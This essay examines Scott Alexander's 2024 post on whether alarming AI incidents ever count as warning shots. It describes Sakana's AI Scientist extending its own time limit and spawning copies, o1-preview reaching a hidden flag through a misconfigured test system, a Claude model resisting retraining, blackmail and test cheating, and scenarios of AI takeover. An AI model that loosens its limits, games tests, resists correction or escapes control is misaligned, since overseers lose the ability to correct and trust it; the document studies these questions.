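# Moving goalposts on alarming AI behavior and the futility of warning shots

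## The two incidents behind the 2024 post

Scott Alexander is the pen name of Scott Alexander Siskind, a psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area. He launched the blog Slate Star Codex in 2013 and its successor, Astral Codex Ten, in January 2021. He writes about medicine and philosophy, and regularly about artificial intelligence. People in the AI industry read him, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has praised the blog. On 18 September 2024 he published *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* on Astral Codex Ten. The title refers to two systems then in the news: the AI Scientist, a research program from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, and o1, an OpenAI model nicknamed Strawberry. Both are now obsolete and far weaker than the models behind the incidents of 2026.

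Each system had done something that writers on AI risk had long described as a danger sign. Alexander looked into both cases and found neither frightening. He then asked what it would mean for an AI to be "Actually Dangerous", since the behaviors people used to give as examples seem to stop alarming them when a real system shows them.

In this report, an agent is an AI model set to pursue a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web connection. A sandbox is a closed computing environment where developers test a model so that its actions do not reach other systems. A red line is a behavior that people name in advance as the point at which they should stop or change course. Alexander uses this term himself and ends his post by complaining that such lines are hard to draw.

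The terms "warning shot" and "near miss" come from the wider debate, and Alexander's text uses neither. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, whether or not anyone treats it as a warning. A warning shot is an AI incident that does limited or no harm but that people take as evidence of a much larger danger. The two 2024 incidents came nowhere near causing serious harm, so they can matter only as possible warning shots.

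### Sakana's AI Scientist

The company announced its system on 13 August 2024. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) described it as the first framework to carry a machine-learning project from idea to finished paper without human involvement. The system was a program that sent requests to existing language models and acted on the replies. The researchers tried four models, including Claude Sonnet 3.5 and GPT-4o.

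A run began with a small working program, such as one that trains a miniature language model on the works of Shakespeare in a few minutes. The system used a language model to propose about fifty ideas for changing the program and grade each for interest, novelty and feasibility. It also searched a database of published papers to discard ideas too close to existing work. It then handed over to Aider, an open-source coding assistant that asks a language model for code changes and applies them. Aider planned a list of experiments, edited the program, ran it and kept notes on the results. If an experiment crashed or took too long, the system sent the error back to Aider, which could try up to four times to fix the code. Most of the later argument about the time limit depends on this rule.

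After the experiments, the system filled in a blank conference paper template section by section and looked up references. A separate reviewing program then scored the paper and recommended accepting or rejecting it. This program ran on GPT-4o and followed the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The whole process cost about $10 to $15 per paper.

Alexander wrote that the system was "not really" any good, and the researchers' own case study supports him. In the paper they chose to examine at length, the system reported a change from 0.090 to 0.093 as a 3.3 percent improvement, although lower is better on that measure. It also misidentified the type of chip it had run on, which it could not have known. The automated reviewer rejected that paper. In an independent test reported in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025),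 five of the system's twelve ideas failed because of coding errors.

Alexander wrote, with the proviso "if I'm understanding right", that the AI reviewer had accepted only one paper in eighty. Lu and colleagues don't say how many it accepted. Their tables list a total of 290 finished papers, 83 of them by Claude Sonnet 3.5, the model that wrote the best ones. They report an average score and a top score for each of the twelve batches (three topics, four models). The pass mark was 6, a "weak accept", and only one batch reached it: Sonnet's 38 papers on diffusion models, which are best known for generating images. So at least one paper passed. If exactly one did, Alexander's ratio is about right for Sonnet's output but too high for the whole system, which had one acceptance in 290. If several papers tied at 6, his ratio is too low. There were probably not many, since the batch averaged 3.8.

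He also found it suspicious that none of the dozen or so publicly released papers was the accepted one. The ten papers the researchers highlighted did all score between 3 and 5, but the suspicion looks unfair because the researchers also linked to a public archive of every paper and log.

The reviewer was fairly lenient, yet in almost every batch the highest score it gave was below the pass mark. On 500 real conference submissions, its overall accuracy was 65 percent, compared with 66 percent for human reviewers, on a measure that weights accepted and rejected papers equally. But it wrongly passed 31 percent of the papers that deserved rejection, while humans pass 17 percent. Alexander noted that those submissions might have been in the model's training data. The researchers acknowledge this, but their preliminary checks found no sign that the models had memorized the reviews.

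Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* that they submitted three papers from a later version of the system to a workshop at ICLR, another major conference, in 2025. Human reviewers scored one above the acceptance threshold, and the researchers withdrew it, as arranged beforehand. The workshop accepted 70 percent of submissions, people had picked the three papers from a larger pool, and the team judged that none of them met the standard of the main conference. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) published an account of the whole project in *Nature* in March of that year.

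### The time limit

The system drew attention in August 2024 for how it behaved while running experiments, not for its mediocre papers. In a section on safe code execution, Lu and colleagues reported that when experiments overran the time limit, the system had in some cases edited the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. In one run it wrote code that relaunched itself, and the copies multiplied until a person had to step in. In another it saved its progress so often that it filled nearly a terabyte of storage. The researchers saw "potential implications for AI safety" in the way the system bypassed their constraints. Sakana AI's public announcement listed the time-limit edits and the relaunching under the heading "Bloopers".

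Press coverage focused on the time limit. NISO's *Sakana's AI Scientist Creates a Stir!* (2024), a notice from a standards body for libraries and publishers, passed on the opening of an Ars Technica report, which mentions the system's unexpected attempts to modify its own code. Alexander's post slightly exaggerated the episode, saying that the AI could not write a good paper in the time allowed and "hacked itself to remove the limit". The limit actually applied to running the experiments, and writing the paper was a separate stage. In the one edit for which there are figures, the system raised the limit from two hours to four rather than removing it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of such anecdotes co-written by two of the system's creators, reproduces that edit.

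Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI risk, gave the alarmed reading within two days, in *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger*. He saw the program as seeking more computing time, more storage and more copies of itself in order to write a paper, and called this instrumental convergence. This is the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown, because those help with nearly any goal. If this is right, an AI could become dangerous without anyone giving it a dangerous goal. Mowshowitz did not think Sakana's program was a threat. He called it a "harmless toy example" and was pleased to have such an example.

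Alexander preferred the account of Jimmy Koppel, the only person he could find who had looked into the matter in depth. Koppel gave a deflationary explanation, one that traces an incident to ordinary causes and so makes it seem unthreatening. Aider shows a language model an error and asks for a fix. In this case the program had run out of time, and the obvious way to get rid of that error is to remove the timeout. Koppel thought the system's creators gave it too much credit for cleverness. Alexander added that the system was a coding tool and that nobody had tried to stop it from changing that code.

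The 2024 paper supports Koppel on the mechanism, since its description of the normal workflow includes sending timeouts to Aider as faults to repair. It supports Alexander too, because the researchers admit to "minimal direct sandboxing". (In the 2026 retelling by Dharna and colleagues the program ran in a "controlled sandbox". The earlier description is more believable: the researchers wrote it at the time, and they went on to recommend strict sandboxing to anyone else who ran the system.)

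A reader who commented under *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger* argued that the incident was even less alarming. He went through the code Sakana had released and found no instruction telling the model to leave the time limit alone. The edited file also appeared to be the experiment script, which the system was supposed to edit, rather than the separate program that ran the experiments. If that is correct, the system did not "hack itself" even in a loose sense. He acknowledged a gap in his evidence, since the published screenshots matched none of the released logs and seemed to come from an earlier version of the code.

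Another commenter compared the system to a junior engineer who raises a timeout to make a failing test pass. Such an engineer has misunderstood the job but isn't deceiving anyone. The commenter added that the reason may not matter much, because either way the system treats a limit people set as another obstacle to passing the test. That seems the fairest reading. The episode is decent evidence that a program told to clear an error may do so by loosening a constraint its makers cared about. It is very poor evidence that the program sought time or resources as such, and it cannot show a readiness to break rules, since nobody seems to have told the program not to change the limit.

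### The o1 test

OpenAI's case is harder to dismiss. The company published its o1 safety report on 12 September 2024, six days before Alexander's post. The o1 models reason through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI (2024) had tested their hacking skills with "capture the flag" exercises, a standard computer security format in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a hidden piece of text.

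During one attempt, a bug in OpenAI's testing setup kept the target system from starting, which made the exercise impossible as designed. The model searched for the missing target and found another part of the test system that a configuration mistake had left accessible. It first used that access to investigate why the target was down. When it could not repair the target, it used the same access to get the hidden text in a way the testers had not planned, without solving the puzzle.

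Alexander's account mostly matches OpenAI's, but his statement that the model "edited how the sandboxes worked" goes beyond it. He also leaves out two details that make the event less serious. The model was a version of o1-preview that had not yet had its full safety training, so it was not the product that customers used. Nothing reached the outside world, and OpenAI says that the test system stayed secure and that its security did not depend on the barrier the model got around.

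Another omitted detail points the other way. OpenAI classified the episode as "reward hacking", its term for cases where a model finds an easier way to reach a goal because the task is badly specified or broken. The company wrote that the new models' reasoning skills had made this more frequent, and gave the capture-the-flag attempt as a noteworthy example. It also said that when the models solved an exercise, they usually did so through a shortcut the contest organizers had not foreseen. The models were still weak hackers. With twelve tries at each exercise, the final o1-preview solved 43 percent of those at high-school level, none at college level and about 7 percent at professional level, and OpenAI rated the cybersecurity risk as low.

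OpenAI called the behavior "benign", the sort of troubleshooting it expects its models to perform, but said it also showed "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking". When its goal proved impossible, the model gathered more resources, in this case access to another part of the system, and used them to reach the goal. ZME Science, writing for a general audience, repeated the company's view that the breach was benign and added that even OpenAI admits it is concerning in the larger scheme of things. OpenAI's two judgments are compatible, because a breach can be benign in one incident and still show a pattern that could matter a great deal in a more capable model with wider access.

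Alexander quotes both halves and then sides with the first. He points out that the testers had told a hacking AI to hack, had forgotten to rule themselves out as targets, and had configured their computer so badly that breaking in was easy. His description is fair, but it explains less than Koppel's account of the AI Scientist. In that case, the software sent the model an error with a prompt to fix it, and the fix took a single edit. Nobody pointed o1-preview toward the route it took. It got stuck, explored, tried one fix, abandoned it and found another, all in pursuit of the original goal. OpenAI identified this kind of planning and backtracking as what AI systems had previously lacked for offensive security work.

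The incident still falls well short of a rebellion. The model did what the testers asked, using the kind of methods they asked for, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it disobeyed an instruction, hid its actions or kept the access for later use. The *o1 System Card*, published with the full version of o1 in December 2024, reported that the reward hacking seen in o1-preview's cybersecurity tests had not recurred. OpenAI gave no reason, and either better training or better-built tests would explain it.

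## The argument step by step, with the objections to each step

Alexander doesn't number his steps, but his argument has three:

1. People proposed tests that they thought only an intelligent machine could pass. Machines passed them one after another, and each time people decided that the test had not measured intelligence after all.
2. Around 2010, people had a clear idea of which behaviors would show an AI to be dangerous. AI systems have now shown all of them, and people have discounted those too.
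3. The pattern will continue, so no behavior will seem scary once a real AI has shown it.

Readers can draw a weak or a strong conclusion from this. The weak one is that people tend to explain away alarming incidents one by one, which makes red lines hard to draw. The strong one is that no incident short of catastrophe will persuade the people who would have to act.

Alexander ends on the weak reading. He writes that he "can't even say this is wrong" about the tendency he describes, since nobody should have concluded that ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that imitated a therapist, had solved intelligence. He comes closest to the strong reading when he writes that "nothing will ever seem scary after a real AI does it", but that sentence is about how incidents feel, and a government can restrict a technology that frightens nobody. He also describes a future in which everyone knows that AIs try to escape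 and nobody minds, but he calls it a "weird vision I can't quite rule out". The strong reading needs a further premise about how people in power make decisions, which Alexander doesn't supply.

### The tests of intelligence

Alexander begins with Alan Turing, who suggested in 1950 that a machine able to pass for human in conversation could be said to think. In the 1970s some scientists proposed chess as the test. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, people said it had merely searched through huge numbers of moves. The next test was Winograd schemas, sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that readers resolve by knowing how the world works. Language models learned to solve them, but some researchers suspected that the test sentences had been in the training data. AI then managed art, poetry, mathematical proofs and protein folding, all "in the most ambiguous way possible".

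He offers three explanations and endorses them all. It may be unexpectedly easy to mimic intelligence without having it. Human egos may be so fragile that people will never call a machine intelligent. Or "intelligence" may be a meaningless concept, because its workings always look like search, statistics or pattern matching once someone understands them. He tends to see a single advance as a mere trick, but when he considers many advances together, the doubters seem to be moving the goalposts. On balance he suspects that researchers have broken intelligence down into unintelligent parts. Some commenters on the post asked why he had left out a fourth possibility, that the models really are intelligent.

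Moving the goalposts means replacing a test with a harder one after a machine passes the first, without giving a reason that could have been given beforehand. Replacing a test out of wounded pride fits that definition, but if mimicry turns out to be easy, dropping the test is sensible.

Rad Geek People's Daily's *What I'm Reading* (2024), a blogger's reply to the post, rejects the idea that intelligence is meaningless. The blogger calls it a family-resemblance concept, whose instances, like games, share overlapping features but no single feature common to all. The parts of such a thing need not show what distinguishes the whole. People use many concepts like this without trouble. The blogger still thinks that shifting goalposts are a real problem for anyone who proposes a decisive test. Both points seem right. If intelligence is a loose cluster of abilities, any single test of it will be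 poor, but passing a great many tests is still some evidence of intelligence.

Commenters also defended the people who dropped the tests. Several invoked Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. Among humans, skill at chess may go along with other mental abilities, but engineers who set out to build a chess player could get the skill without the rest. One commenter compared such programs to a crane, which can lift heavy objects but can't walk into a gym and pick up a barbell. Another said that science works by asking a question, learning from the answer that the question was badly framed, and asking a better one. Someone replied by asking why a failed prediction only ever led to a new prediction, and never to doubts about the thinking behind it. The doubters have no good way to show that they have finally asked the right question unless they say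 in advance what would satisfy them.

There was also a dispute about whether machines had passed the first test. In Turing's version, the judge knows that one of the two parties is a machine and tries to work out which. One commenter cited an experiment with five-minute conversations in which people judged GPT-4 to be human 54 percent of the time, ELIZA 22 percent and humans 67 percent. Alexander had written only that language models had either passed already or would within a year or two, so this corrects his account of what had happened more than it weakens his argument.

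He also predicted that in "a few years" an AI-written paper would "sneak over a real journal's publication threshold", and that "nobody will be convinced of anything". Something close to the first part happened in under seven months, though at a workshop, which has a much lower bar than a journal. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) announced the acceptance described above. According to The Decoder's *AI-generated paper passes peer review before planned withdrawal*, the AI-written paper's average rating was 6.33, just above the threshold.

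The second half is harder to score. The people involved were impressed. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Jeff Clune and his co-authors wrote of a "potential paradigm shift" in research, and the Vector Institute, where Clune is a faculty member, dated the shift to the *Nature* article by Lu and colleagues. But they had a stake in the result, and outsiders had plenty of reasons to discount it, including the choice of venue. The forecast was also safe, because few people can have said beforehand that a workshop acceptance would change their minds about machine intelligence.

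### The signs of danger

Alexander lists what people in 2010 would have called dangerous: an AI that lies to users to achieve its goals, does things its creators never programmed and don't want, edits its own code to gain power, or hacks its way out of its testing environment. He says AI has now done all of these and each case turned out to be boring, but perhaps people were right to be bored.

His example of lying is "hallucination", the false statements that language models produce. He calls this lying because researchers who isolate the concept of honesty inside a model find that the model represents the statement as false. But lying is a danger sign when it serves a plan, and inventing a journal reference is far from that. His example of unwanted behavior is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which told a New York Times reporter it loved him and tried to break up his marriage. Almost any faulty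 program does things its makers don't want, so unwanted behavior was never much of a test of danger. A commenter pointed out that bugs often make ordinary scripts with no AI in them take all the memory and processing power they can find.

The remaining two examples are the AI Scientist's change to its time limit and o1-preview's workaround for a broken hacking exercise. The o1-preview example fits its description best, but even there the model was doing the task its testers had set.

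People who dismissed these four cases were right that none of the systems threatened anyone. They could also have given their reason in 2010, which is that a real danger sign would involve an AI acting against its instructions, toward some goal of its own. Alexander's list doesn't include that condition, which is partly why dismissing the cases looks like moving the goalposts.

A harmless incident can still be evidence about later systems, so explanations that play it down are weaker than they seem. One commenter cited the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom causes a flood by doing what he told it to. The commenter wrote that machines doing harm by blindly following badly thought-out instructions have always been a large part of the worry about AI, and that an accidental death is no better for the victim than a planned one. If that is right, Koppel's account of a program that was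 only clearing an error describes the feared mechanism at a harmless scale.

Another commenter explained how a whole society could stay calm without anyone reasoning badly. Experts often predict a capability a year before it arrives, so when it does, they can honestly say they learned nothing new from it. The public did not expect it and ought to be surprised, but people hear the experts and conclude that there is nothing to learn.

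### How weak evidence adds up

A made-up example shows how it can be unreasonable to dismiss a whole series of incidents even when it is reasonable to dismiss each one alone. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI is dangerous, which is the same as odds of 1 to 9. Then an incident occurs that had a 60 percent chance of happening if AI is dangerous and a 50 percent chance if it isn't, a ratio of 1.2. Under Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability, they should multiply their odds by that ratio. The new odds are 1.2 to 9, or about 12 percent, and hardly anyone would change course over two percentage points.

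After ten independent incidents of this kind, the person has multiplied the odds by 1.2 ten times, or by about 6.2 in total. The odds are now 6.2 to 9, or about 41 percent. Someone who treats each incident as too small to matter, and goes back to 10 percent every time, makes only a small mistake each time but ends up at 10 percent instead of 41.

The result depends on the incidents being independent, meaning that, given whether AI is dangerous, one incident doesn't make the others more likely. But real incidents often share a cause. In both 2024 cases, a program was told to get past an obstacle, and the people who built the setup had left a way around it. If a single cause produced all ten incidents, the first provides nearly all the evidence, and the belief should stay near 12 percent. Three separate causes would raise it to about 16 percent.

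The calculation also leaves out the occasions when nothing happened. With the same figures, a quiet occasion has a 40 percent chance if AI is dangerous and a 50 percent chance if it isn't, so each one multiplies the odds that AI is dangerous by 0.8. Five incidents and five quiet occasions would bring the belief down to about 8 percent. Because uneventful runs don't make the news, anyone who adds up headlines will overestimate the danger.

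### Whether danger works like intelligence

Even if Alexander has the history of intelligence tests right, people may react differently to danger. They can deny forever that a chess program is intelligent without anything happening to prove them wrong, but a dangerous system can leave victims. Alexander half-jokingly imagines a future GPT-6 that sometimes "tries to upload itself into an F-16 and bomb stuff", with everyone treating it like a spreadsheet bug. One commenter didn't believe this, arguing that people might dismiss a research bot that escaped its lab and did some useless science, but not an AI that tried to bomb Cleveland. Another called it a fallacy to infer that people who tolerate harmless slips will tolerate lethal ones.

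These objections refute the claim that nothing will *ever* seem scary, if Alexander meant it literally. They don't apply to the weak reading, which is about incidents that come before serious harm, when a red line would be most useful.

People can also get used to harm that they can see. A commenter who works in IT security for a bank said the internet is already a "post-apocalyptic nightmare". Automated break-in attempts start the minute a new server goes online, bots search public code for passwords that programmers published by accident, and strangers have yelled at children through baby monitors. Society has added a few safeguards, blamed some victims and carried on, and the commenter expected it to do the same with AI. Someone else found that prospect reassuring, arguing that if rogue AIs remain a problem for cybersecurity people, they are doing only the kind of damage that anyone with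 internet access could do, and that the military already knows how to keep intruders out of an F-16.

One popular objection was that arguing about "intelligence" had been a mistake from the start. The commenter who raised it wondered whether people should have talked about "effectiveness" instead, meaning the concrete things a system can do. The commenter complained that people in the public debate who deny that AI is intelligent also imply, without arguing for it, that AI poses no threat. Yet a narrow or even unintelligent system could help someone make a biological weapon. The objection seems right, and it weakens Alexander's analogy, because the failure of a test for intelligence is little evidence about whether a test for danger would also fail.

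Talking about abilities doesn't end the argument, however. One reply noted that people can also excuse effectiveness by saying the system was only solving the problem they gave it. Self-improvement, the commenter's own example of a worrying ability, was also hard to define. Someone asked whether ordinary training counts, since a network gets better as it trains.

One commenter proposed a red line at the release of a general-purpose model that anyone can download and that is truly good at hacking, since people would certainly connect it to agents and some of those agents would do harm. Another wanted someone to write a list of tests, seal it in a box and open it whenever a new model comes out. This would prevent developers from training for the tests and critics from rewriting them after the results were in. People would still have to agree beforehand on what to do when a model passed.

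### The same charge against the worried side

Critics say that people who worry about AI have a similar habit of counting every result as bad news. In December 2024 Alexander wrote about an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude resisted attempts to turn it evil. Many readers complained that he could have raised the alarm either way, by saying that the model can fight humans if it resists, or that anyone can easily corrupt it if it doesn't.

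He answered in *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* (2024). He had first pointed one critic to a 2015 wiki entry on corrigibility, an AI's tendency to let humans change its values. The entry showed that the worry was almost a decade older than the result. He admitted that he had done this mostly to score a point, so he went on to explain why an AI's resistance to such changes matters.

He argued that training will leave an AI with a messy collection of goals and gaps where its good behavior fails. For a while, ChatGPT refused to explain how to make methamphetamine but would answer if the user typed the question in alternating capitals. AI companies plan to find such gaps and train them away one at a time. That can work only if the model doesn't hide its faults or pretend that the training has succeeded.

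This answers the complaint well, because it commits Alexander to treating the opposite result as good news, at least for that repair plan. An easily corrupted model would still be a problem, but a different one. He also wrote that he had never thought it plausible that AIs would accept retraining without resistance. If so, the experiment should barely have changed his mind, and it was strong evidence only for people who had expected AIs not to resist.

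Earlier that month, Alexander had addressed a related complaint, that people who warn of danger keep making predictions that fail. His post, *Against the Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, appeared on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024) on 5 December. In it, a doctor's patient wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 mg might not be safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 mg and at 500 mg. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Alexander concludes that a warning of the form "this will happen eventually, and it might be now" does not count as a failed prediction when nothing happens.

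Commenters asked when the doctor should admit that the drug is harmless. One worked out a similar case, in which someone is 99 percent sure that an event will happen in the next 1,000 days, with every day equally likely. The first day without the event should barely lower that confidence, but after 990 such days it should have fallen to about 50 percent. So each failed warning is slight evidence against the danger, just as each small incident is slight evidence for it. Another commenter noted that the calculation is much harder for AI, because nobody knows whether to measure the "dose" in time, computing power or the quantity of training data.

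Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, made the harshest version of the charge. They run Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the dispute. Their target was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by the AI-risk writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They want Yudkowsky and Soares to provide a theory that makes testable predictions about today's systems, not to produce a hostile superintelligence, and they argue that the pair only ever explain results after the fact. They write that the pair did not foresee language models or predict that AI this capable would be so easy to make friendly.

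Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence in an online appendix, including a Claude model that blackmailed, another that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and xAI's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". They take these as signs that AIs have alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that all these behaviors are human ones, and rare. The point about humans is partly fair, because evidence can't favor one theory over another if both predict it equally well. But a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay called alienness a distraction, because a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be a serious danger too.

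Barnett and colleagues also point to the millions of people who use AI every day and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. A fair count has to include these uneventful uses, but they are no more independent of one another than the incidents are, since a million conversations with the same few models share a cause. In another reply on the forum, a commenter complained that when researchers demonstrate a worrying behavior, people dismiss the setup as artificial, even though the researchers only meant to show that the behavior was possible.

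In an earlier online exchange about the same charge, one participant argued that a prediction can test a theory only against a rival that predicts something else. People who expect an AI catastrophe did make risky predictions that set them apart from those who thought general AI would not arrive in their lifetimes, or would be a mere tool. They have made no such prediction that sets them apart from someone who also expects powerful AI agents but thinks they will turn out harmless. An alarming incident therefore doesn't help decide between those two views unless one side said beforehand that it would not happen.

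## Whether a near miss can persuade anyone

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern supplies the strong reading's missing premise in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* (2024). Gwern argues that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Two people can watch the same event and disagree about whether it is a warning or a minor bug that somebody will soon patch. The event can't settle the matter, because in Gwern's usage a warning shot is by definition an event in which nothing bad happened. If somebody had died, people would call it a disaster. Calling an event a warning shot already means being convinced by it, so a person who promises to worry about AI once there is a warning shot hasn't said what would convince them.

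Some definitions of "warning shot" require the event to change minds. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?*, defined the term by an event's effect on a substantial fraction of the people who matter, such as governments and AI researchers. Under such a definition, it is pointless to ask whether warning shots change minds. "Near miss" avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on anyone's reaction.

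### Why a near miss can reassure

Gwern's main example is Sydney, the Microsoft Bing chatbot persona that declared its love to a reporter and threatened to kill users or report them to the police. People found the threats hilarious because Sydney couldn't carry them out. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Bing, treated such episodes as bugs to patch. Users made songs and memes about them, and in August 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen posted "FREE SYDNEY". Similar behavior had by then turned up in later models, most strikingly in the raw version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Gwern thinks those models learned it from the many articles and posts about the original, and that the patches had fixed nothing fundamental. People were no longer interested in another Sydney, which was partly fair, because a model that imitates a famous chatbot from its training data is weaker evidence of danger than the first one was.

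Gwern expects early warnings to look amateurish, even adorable, like a small child who coldly threatens to kill an adult. Adults laugh at the child because children almost always grow into decent people, but nobody has that assurance about AI.

A near miss can even make people more confident. Gwern describes how people respond to lists of Cold War incidents in which commanders almost ordered a nuclear attack, or did order one. Some conclude that the world was lucky, but others argue that the danger was overblown because no city has been hit with a nuclear weapon since 1945.

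A made-up example shows why the second group has a point. Suppose ten near misses all passed without nuclear war. If each carried a 20 percent chance of war, the world had only about an 11 percent chance of getting through all ten. If each carried a 5 percent chance, it had about a 60 percent chance. The record therefore favors the lower figure by more than five to one. But even at 5 percent, ten more near misses would bring a 40 percent chance of war, so there would still be reason to worry. The record is also biased, because a nuclear war might have left nobody to compile it.

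Gwern connects this to the normalization of deviance, in which an organization comes to accept faults it once thought dangerous. When nothing bad follows a fault, people who have reasons to carry on decide it must be harmless, and they tolerate a slightly worse one next time. This can go on for years because major accidents usually require several faults at once. After an accident does happen, investigators find a long history of ignored warnings.

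That trail is weaker evidence than it seems, because investigators study the plants that blew up, not the ones that ignored similar faults for decades without an accident. We would need to count both to know how well a fault predicts an accident. The process is still real and dangerous, and it explains how sensible people could reach the weak reading's result without anyone deciding to ignore a risk.

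### Alarms raised too early

In the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares add a social mechanism they call *The Lemoine Effect*, after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. On their account, the most easily alarmed person raises every alarm about AI too early, and other people correctly dismiss it. By the time the technology improves and the worry becomes reasonable, society has learned to ignore it. They write that a "dull reddish-brown line" gets crossed before the bright red one, and companies and governments get used to ignoring that line as it slowly reddens.

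They list the AI Scientist's attempt to give itself more time among the warning signs the world has ignored. If Koppel was right about the cause, this alarm was itself raised too early, which would fit their theory. They admit that the incidents on their list were small and that nobody knows whether the AIs were only role-playing.

Yudkowsky and Soares have weaker evidence that an alarm can't be raised again. They quote the instructions Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 in 2025, which tell the model to treat its own consciousness as an open question, and they see this as a company suppressing awkward claims. But treating the question as open takes it much more seriously than people took Lemoine's claim, which suggests that his failure hadn't ended the discussion.

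The warning about the ozone layer was also an early alarm, but it was eventually taken seriously. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that common industrial gases could destroy the layer. The chemical industry held off regulation for about a decade. Then in 1985 scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica, and governments agreed to a treaty two years later. It probably helped that the chemists, unlike Lemoine, had been right from the start.

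### Attacks that come too soon

The blogger titotal (2024) argues in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* that AIs' mistakes could provide useful warnings. In this argument, if many AIs want to seize power, the first to try will be one that badly overrates its chances, and its failure will frighten people into cooperating against the rest. The principle is named after a video-game player who charged into battle while his team was still planning.

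In a toy model, a thousand hostile AIs each estimate how many years they must prepare before attacking. The right answer is ten, and their guesses average ten with a standard deviation of two, so most of them are nearly right. But the AI with the lowest guess attacks first, typically after a little under four years. With only ten AIs, the first attack typically comes after about seven and a half.

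The model treats the guesses as independent, but they may not be. In *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, Evan Hubinger thought advanced AIs would probably be very similar. If the first one is deceptive and its makers miss this in training, many near-identical systems could go into use and all turn on people at once. A thousand copies of one AI are closer to one guess than to a thousand. An AI could also allow for its own overconfidence and wait longer, but titotal reasonably replies that one reckless AI is enough to give the others away.

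The essay is less encouraging than its thesis suggests about whether failed attacks would frighten people. In its imagined future, people dismiss the first escaped AIs as bad malware, and they also dismiss clumsy attempts to break into banks. An AI that kills several people makes world news and prompts regulation, but trust begins to return after a few quiet years. Governments ban most AI development only after another AI starts an outbreak that kills several thousand. In this story Gwern is right about near misses, and it takes deaths to persuade people. But if "catastrophe" in the strong reading means human extinction, the story contradicts that reading, because governments act after far fewer deaths.

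In the discussion under Hubinger's post, when GPT-3 was the model people argued about, one participant graded possible warnings by severity and estimated the probability of each. The participant assumed that progress would be gradual and that nobody would have solved the problem by the time AIs could deliberately cause damage of that severity.

| Grade | Example | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Minor, with no real change in caution | A robot hand that only looks as if it is grasping a ball | Already happened |
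| Minor, with some damage, mostly to trust | A cleaning robot that knowingly sweeps dust under the rug | 95% |
| Moderate, comparable to a crime | An AI running a company embezzles money | 90% |
| Major, and huge news | An AI blows up a building and hides its plan from everyone | 60% |
| An attempt to take over the world that fails | None given | 20% |

The participant said they gave the last figure mainly to avoid ruling the event out. The list is useful because it separates whether warnings will happen from whether they will change behavior, which people often confuse. Warnings of some kind were nearly certain and had already begun, but those most likely to change behavior were the least likely to happen.

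### What earlier shocks changed

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Rear Admiral Rawson Bennett of the US Navy called it "a hunk of iron almost anyone could launch". This was a typical attempt to play down an alarming event, and it failed. Americans already knew vaguely about Soviet bombs and missiles, but a satellite overhead made them think about what else a rocket could carry. Within a year Congress had passed a large education act, and by 1959 the budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, was triple its pre-launch level.

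As with Sputnik, a harmless event can prompt a government to act even when an official plays it down. But Sputnik was a rival's success and set off a race, so it is poor evidence that an AI incident would lead to restraint.

The accident at Three Mile Island is a closer match. In March 1979 a reactor at the Pennsylvania nuclear plant partly melted down. It released very little radiation and killed nobody at the time, but about 140,000 people left the area. A presidential commission forced changes in how the government regulated reactors, the industry set up its own inspection body, and the United States approved no new commercial reactor until 2012. The near miss persuaded many people, including people with power, so it is the best single counterexample to the strong reading, though it produced no international treaty. But the country already had a regulator and a public that feared radiation,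 and a film about a very similar accident had opened twelve days earlier.

Pessimists prefer other examples. *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (Soares, 2022) argues from governments' response to COVID-19, and the book's supplement takes this up in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025). Some biologists had long warned about laboratory work that makes viruses more dangerous. Such research continued largely unrestricted around the world even after a pandemic killed millions and nobody could rule out a laboratory leak as its source. Yudkowsky and Soares also cite the attacks of 11 September 2001. United States officials who already wanted a war with Iraq used the opportunity to overthrow its government, which had little to do with the attacks. Similarly, they say, a minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence if people in government were ready to propose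 one.

Another pessimist considered a scenario in which people in 2023 had blamed AI for an event at least a tenth as deadly and shocking as the 2001 attacks, with human-level AI due in 2050. The writer gave an 85 percent chance that the event would make no major difference, 12 percent that it would make things much worse and 3 percent that it would make them much better. The writer reasoned that a shock makes people more afraid but doesn't teach them what to do. The writer called the numbers unstable guesses, and Three Mile Island suggests that the 85 percent is too high, at least for action inside one country.

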